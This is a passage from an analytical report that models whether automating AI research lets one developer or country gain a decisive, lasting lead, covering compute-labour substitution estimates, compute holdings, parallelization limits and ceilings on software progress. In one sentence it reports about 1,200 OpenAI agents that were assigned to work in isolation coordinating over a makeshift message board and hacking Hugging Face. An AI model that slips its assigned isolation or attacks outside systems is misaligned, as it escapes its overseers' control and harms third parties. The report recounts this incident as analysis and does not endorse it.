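| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| In between (σ = 1, labour's weight one-third) | r above 3 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

The condition in the bottom row would produce an explosion even with a fixed human workforce, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* describes that condition as fairly implausible.

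### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

That paper, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is the main attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so if labs can easily replace labour with compute, they should have bought far more compute per employee.

They did, and a version of the model based on raw compute gives σ = 2.58, so the inputs look like strong substitutes. But researchers may care less about the amount of compute than about how many experiments they can run near the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate a second version, which divides research compute by training compute. As models grew, each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and labs bought more compute anyway. This version gives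 σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Either version alone would settle the question in opposite directions. Several checks in the paper show how stable the two estimates are:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
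| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the results qualitatively similar throughout, but for forecasting it matters most whether σ exceeds 1. The estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1, and the estimate of 0.89 is itself below 1. The case for easy substitution is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

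The frontier-experiments estimates are more consistent, but this may be due to an assumption about research compute. The labs do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it to one-third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run never changed, so the estimates depend only on how headcounts moved with prices and contain no independent information about experiments.

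A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, gives a very different split, with about 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute going to final training runs and the rest to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. An error in the level would not bias σ if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The other data are also rough, since the headcounts include staff who don't do research and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

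### Evidence since 2025

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly with AI systems replacing some of the people. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also describe the evidence as mixed. They are mainly unsure whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so. AI researchers could also favour approaches that need fewer experiments. More efficient software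 would not solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion.

Past progress gives some reason to expect that scale will keep mattering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. Leakage closes less of the gap if the leaked ideas only work with more chips than the follower has. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping a developer that lacks the training compute to use them. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would then trail by 14 months, the same as when experiments limit the pace of progress, even if it had stolen all the leader's algorithms.

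Results from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) point the other way. This benchmark measures how much experimental compute good research judgement can save. The tested model proposes experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding model runs them on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human expert on each task (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend continued, a fivefold improvement would take about seven months.

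More thinking also seemed to replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older Claude model write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, while total cost rose 53 percent. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results, which could eventually make some experiments unnecessary.

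These results concern small problems that can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models have therefore improved faster at reaching a given result with less compute than at producing better results. None of their submitted solutions contained a structural component that was new to the literature.

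Better judgement does not necessarily help the follower either. If the follower's AI has judgement as good as the leader's, both save compute in the same proportion and the ratio stays fivefold. If the leader's AI has better judgement, the leader's effective advantage is more than fivefold.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a test in which extra compute made no consistent difference. OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on H100s instead of slower chips, and the average score that AI reviewers gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experimental design was holding the agent back. That is plausible for this agent, but one that designs experiments well might soon run short of compute.

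### How much compute each developer has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading American developers at the end of 2025, expressed as the number of H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed. The table's last column, calculated for this report, shows the steady lag behind OpenAI if experiments limit research, all five developers devote the same share of their compute to research, and compute doubles every six months.

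| Developer | H100 equivalents (90 percent interval) | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | 0.8 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | 3.3 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) | 4.8 months |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) | 9.0 months |

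None of these ratios is close to fivefold. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute. Compute also does not determine who is ahead. SpaceXAI's Grok 4 trailed OpenAI's o3 by 2.8 months rather than nine. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored highest on TasteVal, although Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Leakage, skill and different research priorities could all explain such differences.

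Compute can also change hands quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceXAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. If the two companies' compute were otherwise at end-2025 levels, the transfer would raise Anthropic's compute advantage over SpaceXAI from 1.9-fold to 4.7-fold and the steady lag between them from about 6 months to more than 13. However, SpaceXAI was planning to expand its second site to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. Lifland conjectured that strong companies might obtain compute from weaker rivals, and there is now at least one example. A leader with fast-growing revenue could pay for more such deals.

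AI companies split their compute between research and serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research and development in 2024. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If that share was 73 percent, Anthropic had as much research compute as OpenAI. A follower with fewer customers can therefore be closer to the leader in research compute than its total compute suggests, at least until it needs the revenue from serving more customers.

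Knowing how labs split research compute between experiments and AI researchers would help show which of the two determines the pace of research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on AI researchers.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which matches the six-month doubling time in the examples. The world's total grew more slowly, tripling in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the compute operating at the end of that year. If they started at 20 percent and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to roughly the pace of the whole industry, because few other chips would be left to rent. That slowdown alone could lengthen leads. When compute triples each year instead of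 quadrupling, the steady lag for a fivefold ratio rises from 14 months to almost 18.

### National totals and single projects

The difference between countries is much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American technology companies owned more than 70 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It may overstate what the companies' chips can do, because Huawei's chips, now China's largest source of AI compute, may perform below their rated speed.

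But a country's best developer may control only part of its compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that success depends on how much compute a country concentrates in a single project, so China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips while American compute stayed scattered. By Epoch AI's newer figures, five percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents is about a million, less than the 1.74 million OpenAI used by itself. The table compares OpenAI's figure with the shares produced by different divisions of the Chinese total.

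| Division of Chinese compute | Largest Chinese project | Steady lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among five developers | 200,000 | 19 months |
| Two-thirds in one project | 670,000 | 8 months |
| All in one project | 1 million | 5 months |

Pooling therefore shortens the lag by more than a year without adding any chips. But it would take the pooled chips away from every other use, so the bottom row is a limit rather than a forecast. The United States could pool its compute too. If one American project had all the chips of the five large owners, it would have about 14 times the compute of a fully pooled Chinese project, and the steady lag would be almost two years.

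The measured lag of Chinese models, about seven months on average since 2023, is far shorter than the 19 months in the top row. Chinese developers had not pooled their compute, so leakage, smuggled chips and rented computing probably explain much of the difference.

### A single winner or a bounded lead

The raw-compute estimate of σ and the TasteVal results favour a single winner if r is also above 1. AI labour could then replace experiments, and the developer with the most compute would move further ahead even if all developers automated research on the same day. The frontier-experiments estimate, a two-thirds weight on compute and the importance of scale favour a bounded lead. Differences in compute would then keep followers a roughly constant number of months behind, and leakage would shorten that lag.

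The case for a bounded lead seems slightly stronger. Even at σ = 1, with a one-third weight on labour, r would have to exceed 3 for the lead to grow without limit, and few published estimates of r are that high. But this argument depends on spending shares from a period when people did the research, and those shares may be a poor guide to the value of much better AI researchers.

A bounded lead can also be large. With a fivefold compute ratio and r = 1, the leader ends up with five times the follower's chips and five times its software level, or 25 times its effective compute. The bound may also take time to apply. At σ = 0.83 with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort about tenfold, well below the 32-fold ceiling. With p = 0.6, that initially makes progress four times as fast. A leader that automated its research six months before its follower could therefore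 gain up to two years of software progress at the old pace before the follower also sped up, less whatever it lost as ideas became harder to find.

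## Diminishing returns to parallel research

A developer with more compute can run more AI researchers, but a thousand researchers working at once make less than a thousand times as much progress as one. The parallelization exponent, p, measures how much less. At p = 0.6, a thousand researchers make progress about 63 times as fast as one, and at p = 0.3 only about eight times as fast. A lower p weakens the leader's feedback and makes extra compute less valuable, so it usually helps the follower. The calculations below are original unless the text names a source.

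### Duplication, sequence and coordination

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, because it can do the same thing twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling research inputs may not double research output, since a second copy of the same paper or blueprint is worth almost nothing. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to repeat one another's work because they share biases. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

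Some research steps also have to happen in sequence. Researchers cannot interpret an experiment before it ends, and each stage of a training run depends on the one before. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to AI-assisted work, this limits how much adding researchers can speed up a project. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, a thousand researchers finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of researchers can finish it more than ten times as fast.

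Researchers also spend time dividing up the work and combining their results. By Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* also uses, the time a team spends communicating grows with the square of its size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without any training. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents can evidently coordinate in large numbers, but we can't tell from this incident how much more 1,200 of them achieve than 100.

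### Epoch AI's model of parallelization

The basic growth equation puts no limit on what parallel research can achieve. At p = 0.6, a workforce ten times larger works four times as fast, however large it already was. Ho and Whitfill object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a well-known AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

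Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join its staff, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and adds them to the growth model:

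effective research = the smaller of (raw research inputs) and (the inputs that parallelization technology can put to use at once)

Anthropic's agent teams are one tool for coordinating many AI agents on a single project. Better tools raise the limit on how much parallel research is useful, but developing them is also research and faces the same constraints.

Trammell thinks that the technology for parallelizing research has usually kept up with the supply of researchers, so historical data provide little evidence about what happens when it doesn't. Automation could greatly expand that supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models.

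In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. The usual results hold if it rises at least as fast as the workforce. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

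The table applies a simplified version of this model to the standard example. It assumes that each developer is already at the ceiling when it automates its research.

| Growth in usable researchers per doubling of software | Course of progress | Gap in month 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Explosion | 177-fold |
| 87 percent | Slower explosion | 15-fold |
| 78 percent | Steady exponential growth | 8-fold |
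| 62 percent | Slowing growth | 4-fold |

A ceiling that lags only slightly behind the workforce therefore removes most of the gap. It can also cancel an advantage in compute. If current tools can coordinate at most 100,000 AI researchers, a leader with a million makes progress no faster than a follower with 100,000, unless the leader has better tools.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but argues that whether parallelization limits delay it depends on a quantity researchers have barely studied. One reader replied that AI systems able to exchange internal states directly, instead of writing to one another, would largely solve the coordination problem. Such systems would still have to wait for experiments. Trammell also expects a large one-off jump in how many researchers can work together once machines replace people. If that jump is big enough,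 the limits may not matter until after the leader has a decisive lead.

### Holding r or d fixed

Even without a ceiling, lowering p weakens the feedback, p − d. The size of this effect depends on what else the modeller holds constant. The next table shows what happens when p is halved in the standard example.

| p | Held fixed | d | r | Gap in month 6 | Gap in month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
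| 0.6 | – | 0.5 | 1.2 | 10-fold | 177-fold |
| 0.3 | r | 0.25 | 1.2 | 9-fold | 19-fold |
| 0.3 | d | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.7-fold | 2.6-fold |

If r stays at 1.2, halving p also halves d, and the gap still widens. If d stays at 0.5, halving p lowers r to 0.6, and the gap closes. The effect of halving p is therefore ambiguous unless the modeller also reports whether r or d was held fixed.

Holding r fixed makes sense when the uncertainty is about the true value of p, because forecasters can estimate the ratio of p to d from historical growth rates better than they can estimate either number. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, software efficiency tripled each year while compute spending grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. With a two-thirds weight on compute, these rates imply an r of about 0.96 before allowing for fixed compute, whatever the value of p. A forecaster who lowers p but still accepts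 the growth data must lower d as well. Holding d fixed is better for studying a real change in how well researchers work together. Better coordination tools, for instance, would raise p without making ideas easier or harder to find.

Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently, so d adjusts in every run. This is why changing p barely affected the gap produced by a six-month lead in the earlier test of their model. If d instead starts at 0.25, the value implied by their medians, the gap ranges from 1.3 years of progress at p = 0.15 to about 10 at p = 0.6. That range is almost as wide as the one from varying r.

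The gap also depends on the starting pace. Both runs with p = 0.3 assume that software doubles in two months when AI takes over, but a lower p also reduces the initial speed-up from automation. Suppose automation multiplies the number of researchers by 30 and changes nothing else. Progress then becomes 7.7 times as fast at p = 0.6 but only 2.8 times as fast at p = 0.3, so the first doubling takes 5.5 months instead of two. The gap in month 20 falls to 2.3-fold with r fixed and 1.7-fold with d fixed. Reports of sensitivity runs on p should therefore state the assumptions about r, d and the starting pace.

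### How the penalty shrinks a compute advantage

A heavier penalty also makes having fewer researchers less of a handicap. At the same software level, a follower with a tenth of the leader's parallel researchers works at a quarter of the leader's speed if p is 0.6, and at half if p is 0.3. The table shows the effect on the standard example, in which both developers start at a two-month doubling time if they have equal compute.

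| p and r | Gap in month 20, equal compute | Gap in month 20, follower with one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, r = 1.2 | 177-fold | about 37,000-fold |
| p = 0.3, r = 1.2 | 19-fold | about 370-fold |
| p = 0.3, r = 0.6 | 2.6-fold | 11-fold |

The shortage of compute multiplies the gap by about 200 in the top row, but only by about 4 in the bottom one.

These figures apply when AI labour sets the pace of research. If experiments set the pace and compute keeps growing, a lower p doesn't change the follower's steady lag. It only makes the lag settle more slowly, with a half-life of about 20 months instead of ten at p = 0.3.

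### Evidence for the size of the penalty

The penalty in these models comes from growth economics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that Jones's 1995 equation includes an exponent of at most 1 for the "stepping-on-toes effect", meaning duplication and poor coordination. Davidson and Houlden set this exponent at 0.6. They multiply it by 0.5, the share of software progress they attribute to cognitive labour rather than experiments, to get their median p of 0.3. The cases p = 0.6 and p = 0.3 can therefore describe the same degree of duplication and poor coordination, with only the second accounting for the need for experiments.

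Estimates from AI research do not support 0.6 or any other precise value. Ho and Whitfill fitted the growth equation to counts of published papers in three AI fields. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates from those fits and got a stepping-on-toes exponent of 1.40 and a difficulty exponent of 1.01. Taken literally, an exponent of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so there would be no penalty for working in parallel. More likely, the data cannot separate the two exponents, and only their ratio, about 1.4, is informative.

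That uncertainty greatly affects timing. Using the averaged values, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. With the same ratio and initial doubling time of 4.5 months, reaching that speed would take about three years at p = 0.6 and six years at p = 0.3.

The data also come from far smaller changes in the workforce than AI could bring. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year. If a company went from 2,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 20 million, a scale far beyond any research observed so far, the equation would predict a 250-fold speed-up at p = 0.6 and a 16-fold one at p = 0.3.

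Estimates based on spending could also overstate the penalty for AI. When a field expands quickly, wages rise and employers hire less able people, so each extra dollar buys less research even if nobody duplicates anyone's work. Copies of an AI model do not get worse as their number grows, but they may duplicate each other's work more than people do because they approach problems in similar ways.

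The closest experiments with AI use the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The AI company Prime Intellect had coding agents work on it autonomously and recorded about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching for better settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. OpenAI's Codex sometimes spent hours searching the same group of settings. Searching settings is easy to divide among many agents, so the penalty for working in parallel may be light for that task and much heavier for coming up with new ideas.

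METR (2026) estimates that each further 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. This doesn't show whether ten people working together would finish sooner than one person working ten times as long. To measure p, researchers would have to vary the number of simultaneous workers while keeping the time fixed. Trammell proposes doing this with increasingly large groups of AI agents, to see when they start to duplicate work and whether better coordination tools delay this. The history of the speedrun could also help, because improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that depend on one another probably had to come in sequence.

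### Faster and better researchers

The penalty applies to the number of researchers. AI researchers may also think faster than people, and extra speed does not add anyone to coordinate with. In a simple model that Davidson and Houlden use to estimate the initial speed-up, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. In the same model, a 900-fold increase in AI labour speeds up research 7.7-fold if it all comes from more researchers and 30-fold if it all comes from faster thinking. A heavy penalty is therefore a reason to run fewer, faster copies.

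If a leader with ten times the follower's compute could turn all of it into speed, the follower would work at 32 percent of the leader's pace in this model, instead of 50 percent. Feedback would also be stronger if better software made researchers faster rather than more numerous. If the penalty is removed from the standard example, so that p is 1 and d stays at 0.5, the leader's software goes to infinity in under six months, before the follower has automated its research.

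In practice, experiments and training runs would stop that acceleration much earlier. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a limit on how quickly a small advantage can grow, however much research a developer does:

maximum growth rate of the advantage = ln(reproduction number) / development delay

With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of three months, the limit is about 6 percent a month. Leakage of 10 percent a month would then close a small gap no matter how many researchers the leader had. Cutting the delay to one month would raise the limit to 18 percent, enough for the gap to widen despite the leakage.

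More capable researchers could avoid the penalty too. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have much impact. Trammell expects AI's research taste to improve much faster than people's and developers to eventually make AI teams think more diversely than human teams. AI researchers would presumably not leave to found rival companies, and Trammell thinks this could speed up research.

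None of these sources reliably converts better thinking into an equivalent number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden try to when they estimate r, so adding a separate bonus for speed and intelligence to their results would count some of the benefit twice.

If the stepping-on-toes exponent is 0.6, a follower would need 3.2 times as many researchers to match a workforce that thinks twice as fast, and 46 times as many to match one that thinks ten times as fast. A follower that can buy the same chips could also run fewer, faster copies. But if the leader's speed or judgement comes from software that the follower lacks, compensating with more researchers would be very expensive.

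## Limits to software progress and how long a decisive gap lasts

A leader with more or faster AI researchers also runs out of possible software improvements sooner. After that, its software lead can only shrink. To dominate, the leader must use that lead before its followers catch up, or turn it into a longer-lasting advantage, such as factories.

### What limits software on fixed hardware

Software progress on any given hardware must have a limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI with the human brain.

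They first estimate how much less efficiently AI learns than a person does. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and they assume that developers will use about 10^28 to train the first AI that can take over all research. If that AI matches a human expert when given the same computing power, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than the person's, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Both figures are uncertain, so they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

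Then they ask how much better than a brain a learning system could be, and list seven sources of improvement:

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
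| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row is based on a rule for language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the rule applied to brains, people would be learning from far too little data.

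Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they cut it to 10. Adding the first step, the distance from AI to human learning, gives their range of 6 to 16. The cut is a judgement, and it removes 4 orders of magnitude, which is as much as the full width of their range for the first step.

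*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had earlier put the distance to the limit at about 13 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 17. It assumed a training run of 10^29 operations and allowed for a limit up to 12 orders of magnitude above the brain. Under this method, each tenfold increase in the compute needed to automate research moves the limit one order of magnitude further away, because needing more compute means the software was worse to begin with.

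Past progress is a weak guide to the limit on software progress. Davidson and Houlden report that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose a hundredfold in three years, and they know of no gain much larger than that over any period. But that figure measures how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old capability, while the limit concerns how much more capability they can get from a fixed amount of compute.

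Progress may also slow down long before the limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the gains from optimizing for a particular combination of hardware and model size are always limited, and that engineers keep finding more because the combination keeps changing. The combination would change less on a fixed stock of chips. Training data could also run short, since developers have relied on exponential growth in its supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage would slow an explosion but not prevent it. AI could design learning algorithms that need fewer examples, and these would probably work outside the data centre too, much as one algorithm mastered both chess and Go.

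### A millionfold ceiling

An identical follower reaches the ceiling one time lead after the leader, and the software gap then closes. The following original calculations use the standard example with r = 1.2 and no leakage, and let software improve normally until it hits a hard ceiling at a million times its starting level. That is six orders of magnitude, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range. The leader reaches the ceiling in month 21.6, when the follower's level is about 2,400 on the same scale. The gap therefore peaks at just over 400-fold, and it closes when the follower reaches the ceiling in month 27.6.

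| Gap needed for a decisive advantage | Month the leader reaches it | Month the leader loses it | Time above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 14.0 | 24.7 | 10.6 months |
| 100-fold | 18.6 | 23.4 | 4.8 months |
| 300-fold | 21.1 | 22.0 | 1 month |
| 1,000-fold | never | – | none |

With the ceiling, the leader passes the 100-fold threshold but never reaches the 1,000-fold one, so two forecasters who agree on every input to the growth model can still disagree about whether anyone wins. Without a ceiling, raising the threshold from 100-fold to 1,000-fold would only delay the crossing from month 18.6 to month 22.8.

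A threshold also needs a duration. A leader that needs a 100-fold gap for two months has enough time in this example, but one that needs it for six months does not. Neither number is well known, and both depend on what the leader plans to do. (Sytsma's RAND simulations set their thresholds in terms of income instead of software.)

Raising the ceiling on software progress increases the size of the gap far more than its duration. With a ceiling of a billion, the gap peaks at about 17,000-fold and stays above 100-fold for 10.5 months. With a ceiling of a trillion, it peaks at about 2 million-fold but stays above 100-fold for only 13.4 months. However high the ceiling is, the gap closes within the time lead once the leader reaches it. A shorter lead also lowers the peak. With a millionfold ceiling, the gap stays below about 32-fold if the leader starts three months ahead instead of six.

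These calculations assume that software improves as easily as ever until it reaches its ceiling. If r instead falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the gap peaks at about 10-fold in month 9, far short of a 100-fold advantage, and shrinks to about 4.5-fold by month 20. Davidson and Houlden say their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might drop much earlier if further progress requires huge experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, which would be closer to a hard ceiling.

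Compute and leakage also affect the size and duration of the gap. Suppose the follower has a fifth of the leader's compute, both stocks of chips are fixed, and AI labour sets the pace of research. With a hard millionfold ceiling, the follower reaches the ceiling in month 63 instead of month 28, and the gap stays above 100-fold for more than three years. Even after both have reached the ceiling, the leader still has five times the effective compute because it has five times the chips. Leakage narrows the gap. If the developers have equal compute and 5 percent of the log gap leaks each month, the gap is only about 20-fold when the leader reaches the ceiling.

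### The "Meek Models" argument

Developers might also converge without reaching a ceiling, if extra compute buys less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. They measure performance by training loss, using a published scaling law:

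loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective training compute, and 1.7 is the lowest loss any model can reach. Halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much compute. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms give them a further 2.8-fold gain. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

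The next table applies these assumptions to two developers that start level. (The figures are original calculations from the paper's equations.)

| Years since the start | Frontier developer's advantage in compute | Difference in loss | Meek developer's time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70-fold | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | about 340,000-fold | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | about 110 billion-fold | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

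The difference in loss between the frontier developer and the meek developer peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer's compute advantage keeps multiplying. Under an older scaling law, the peak comes closer to ten years after the start. The meek developer's time lag, however, grows by almost six months a year, without limit.

The argument depends on whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to think it does. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so a weaker model's score eventually gets close to the best model's. An ideal observer also needs more text to tell which of two models predicts it better as the difference in their losses shrinks.

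OpenAI's figures suggest small differences in loss can matter a great deal. Pachocki puts the loss of GPT-4 at about 0.91 and says a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table. Reinforcement learning can also give two models with the same loss different abilities, as it did with GPT-4o and o3.

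Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson refined their claim a year later, with two co-authors, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. The paper proves that developers' scores always converge if the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. If the measure has no upper limit, scores converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

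The same ability can often be measured either by the success rate on a fixed task or by the length of task an AI can finish. Suppose one AI makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps and another on 0.1 percent. On a ten-step task, they succeed 90 and 99 percent of the time. But the first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while the second has an even chance at about 690 steps. If both then cut their error rates by a factor of 100, their scores on the ten-step task become almost identical, yet the second can still handle tasks ten times as long.

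In a contest between developers, whether absolute or relative capability matters depends on the use. A follower eventually becomes good enough for a fixed job, such as reproducing a known software vulnerability. But when the job is to beat an opponent, the reward goes to whoever is better at the time, however small the difference. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, but it would still lose to a stronger chess engine. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that its framework does not cover such winner-take-all rewards, and warns that the frontier can pull ahead for a long time before any convergence begins.

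Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They are unsure whether their model applies to AI that trains on its own synthetic data or by reinforcement learning, since such AI may learn skills that go beyond imitating human text. They also accept that rivals might exploit small weaknesses. Their data are mixed. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best ones, but when the researchers used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

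Another objection is that in the model, better algorithms arrive at a steady pace and everyone gets them, whereas a developer with automated research would produce its own, and faster than its rivals. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also measured a faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026, while in the model a frontier developer improves by less each year. Smaller developers will benefit too if the new methods spread, but if OpenAI keeps them secret, the difference in loss could grow for longer than the model predicts.

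### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader doesn't have to keep its software advantage if it can use it to gain something more durable. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that the country ahead in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. His argument needs four premises:

1. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to create more labour, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.
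2. A larger economy on this path therefore outgrows a smaller one.
3. The leader, or a bloc that includes it, gets more than half of world output, so the others cannot outgrow it by trading among themselves.
4. The leader keeps its technology from spreading.

Davidson illustrates the first two with an economy that starts 50 percent larger than its rival. At today's growth rate of 3 percent, it is about 14 years ahead. If both later double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the larger economy 128 times the size of the other.

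The third premise is demanding but possible. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. But Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce about 72 percent of the total, and the same relative growth would give China two-thirds. The United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than half.

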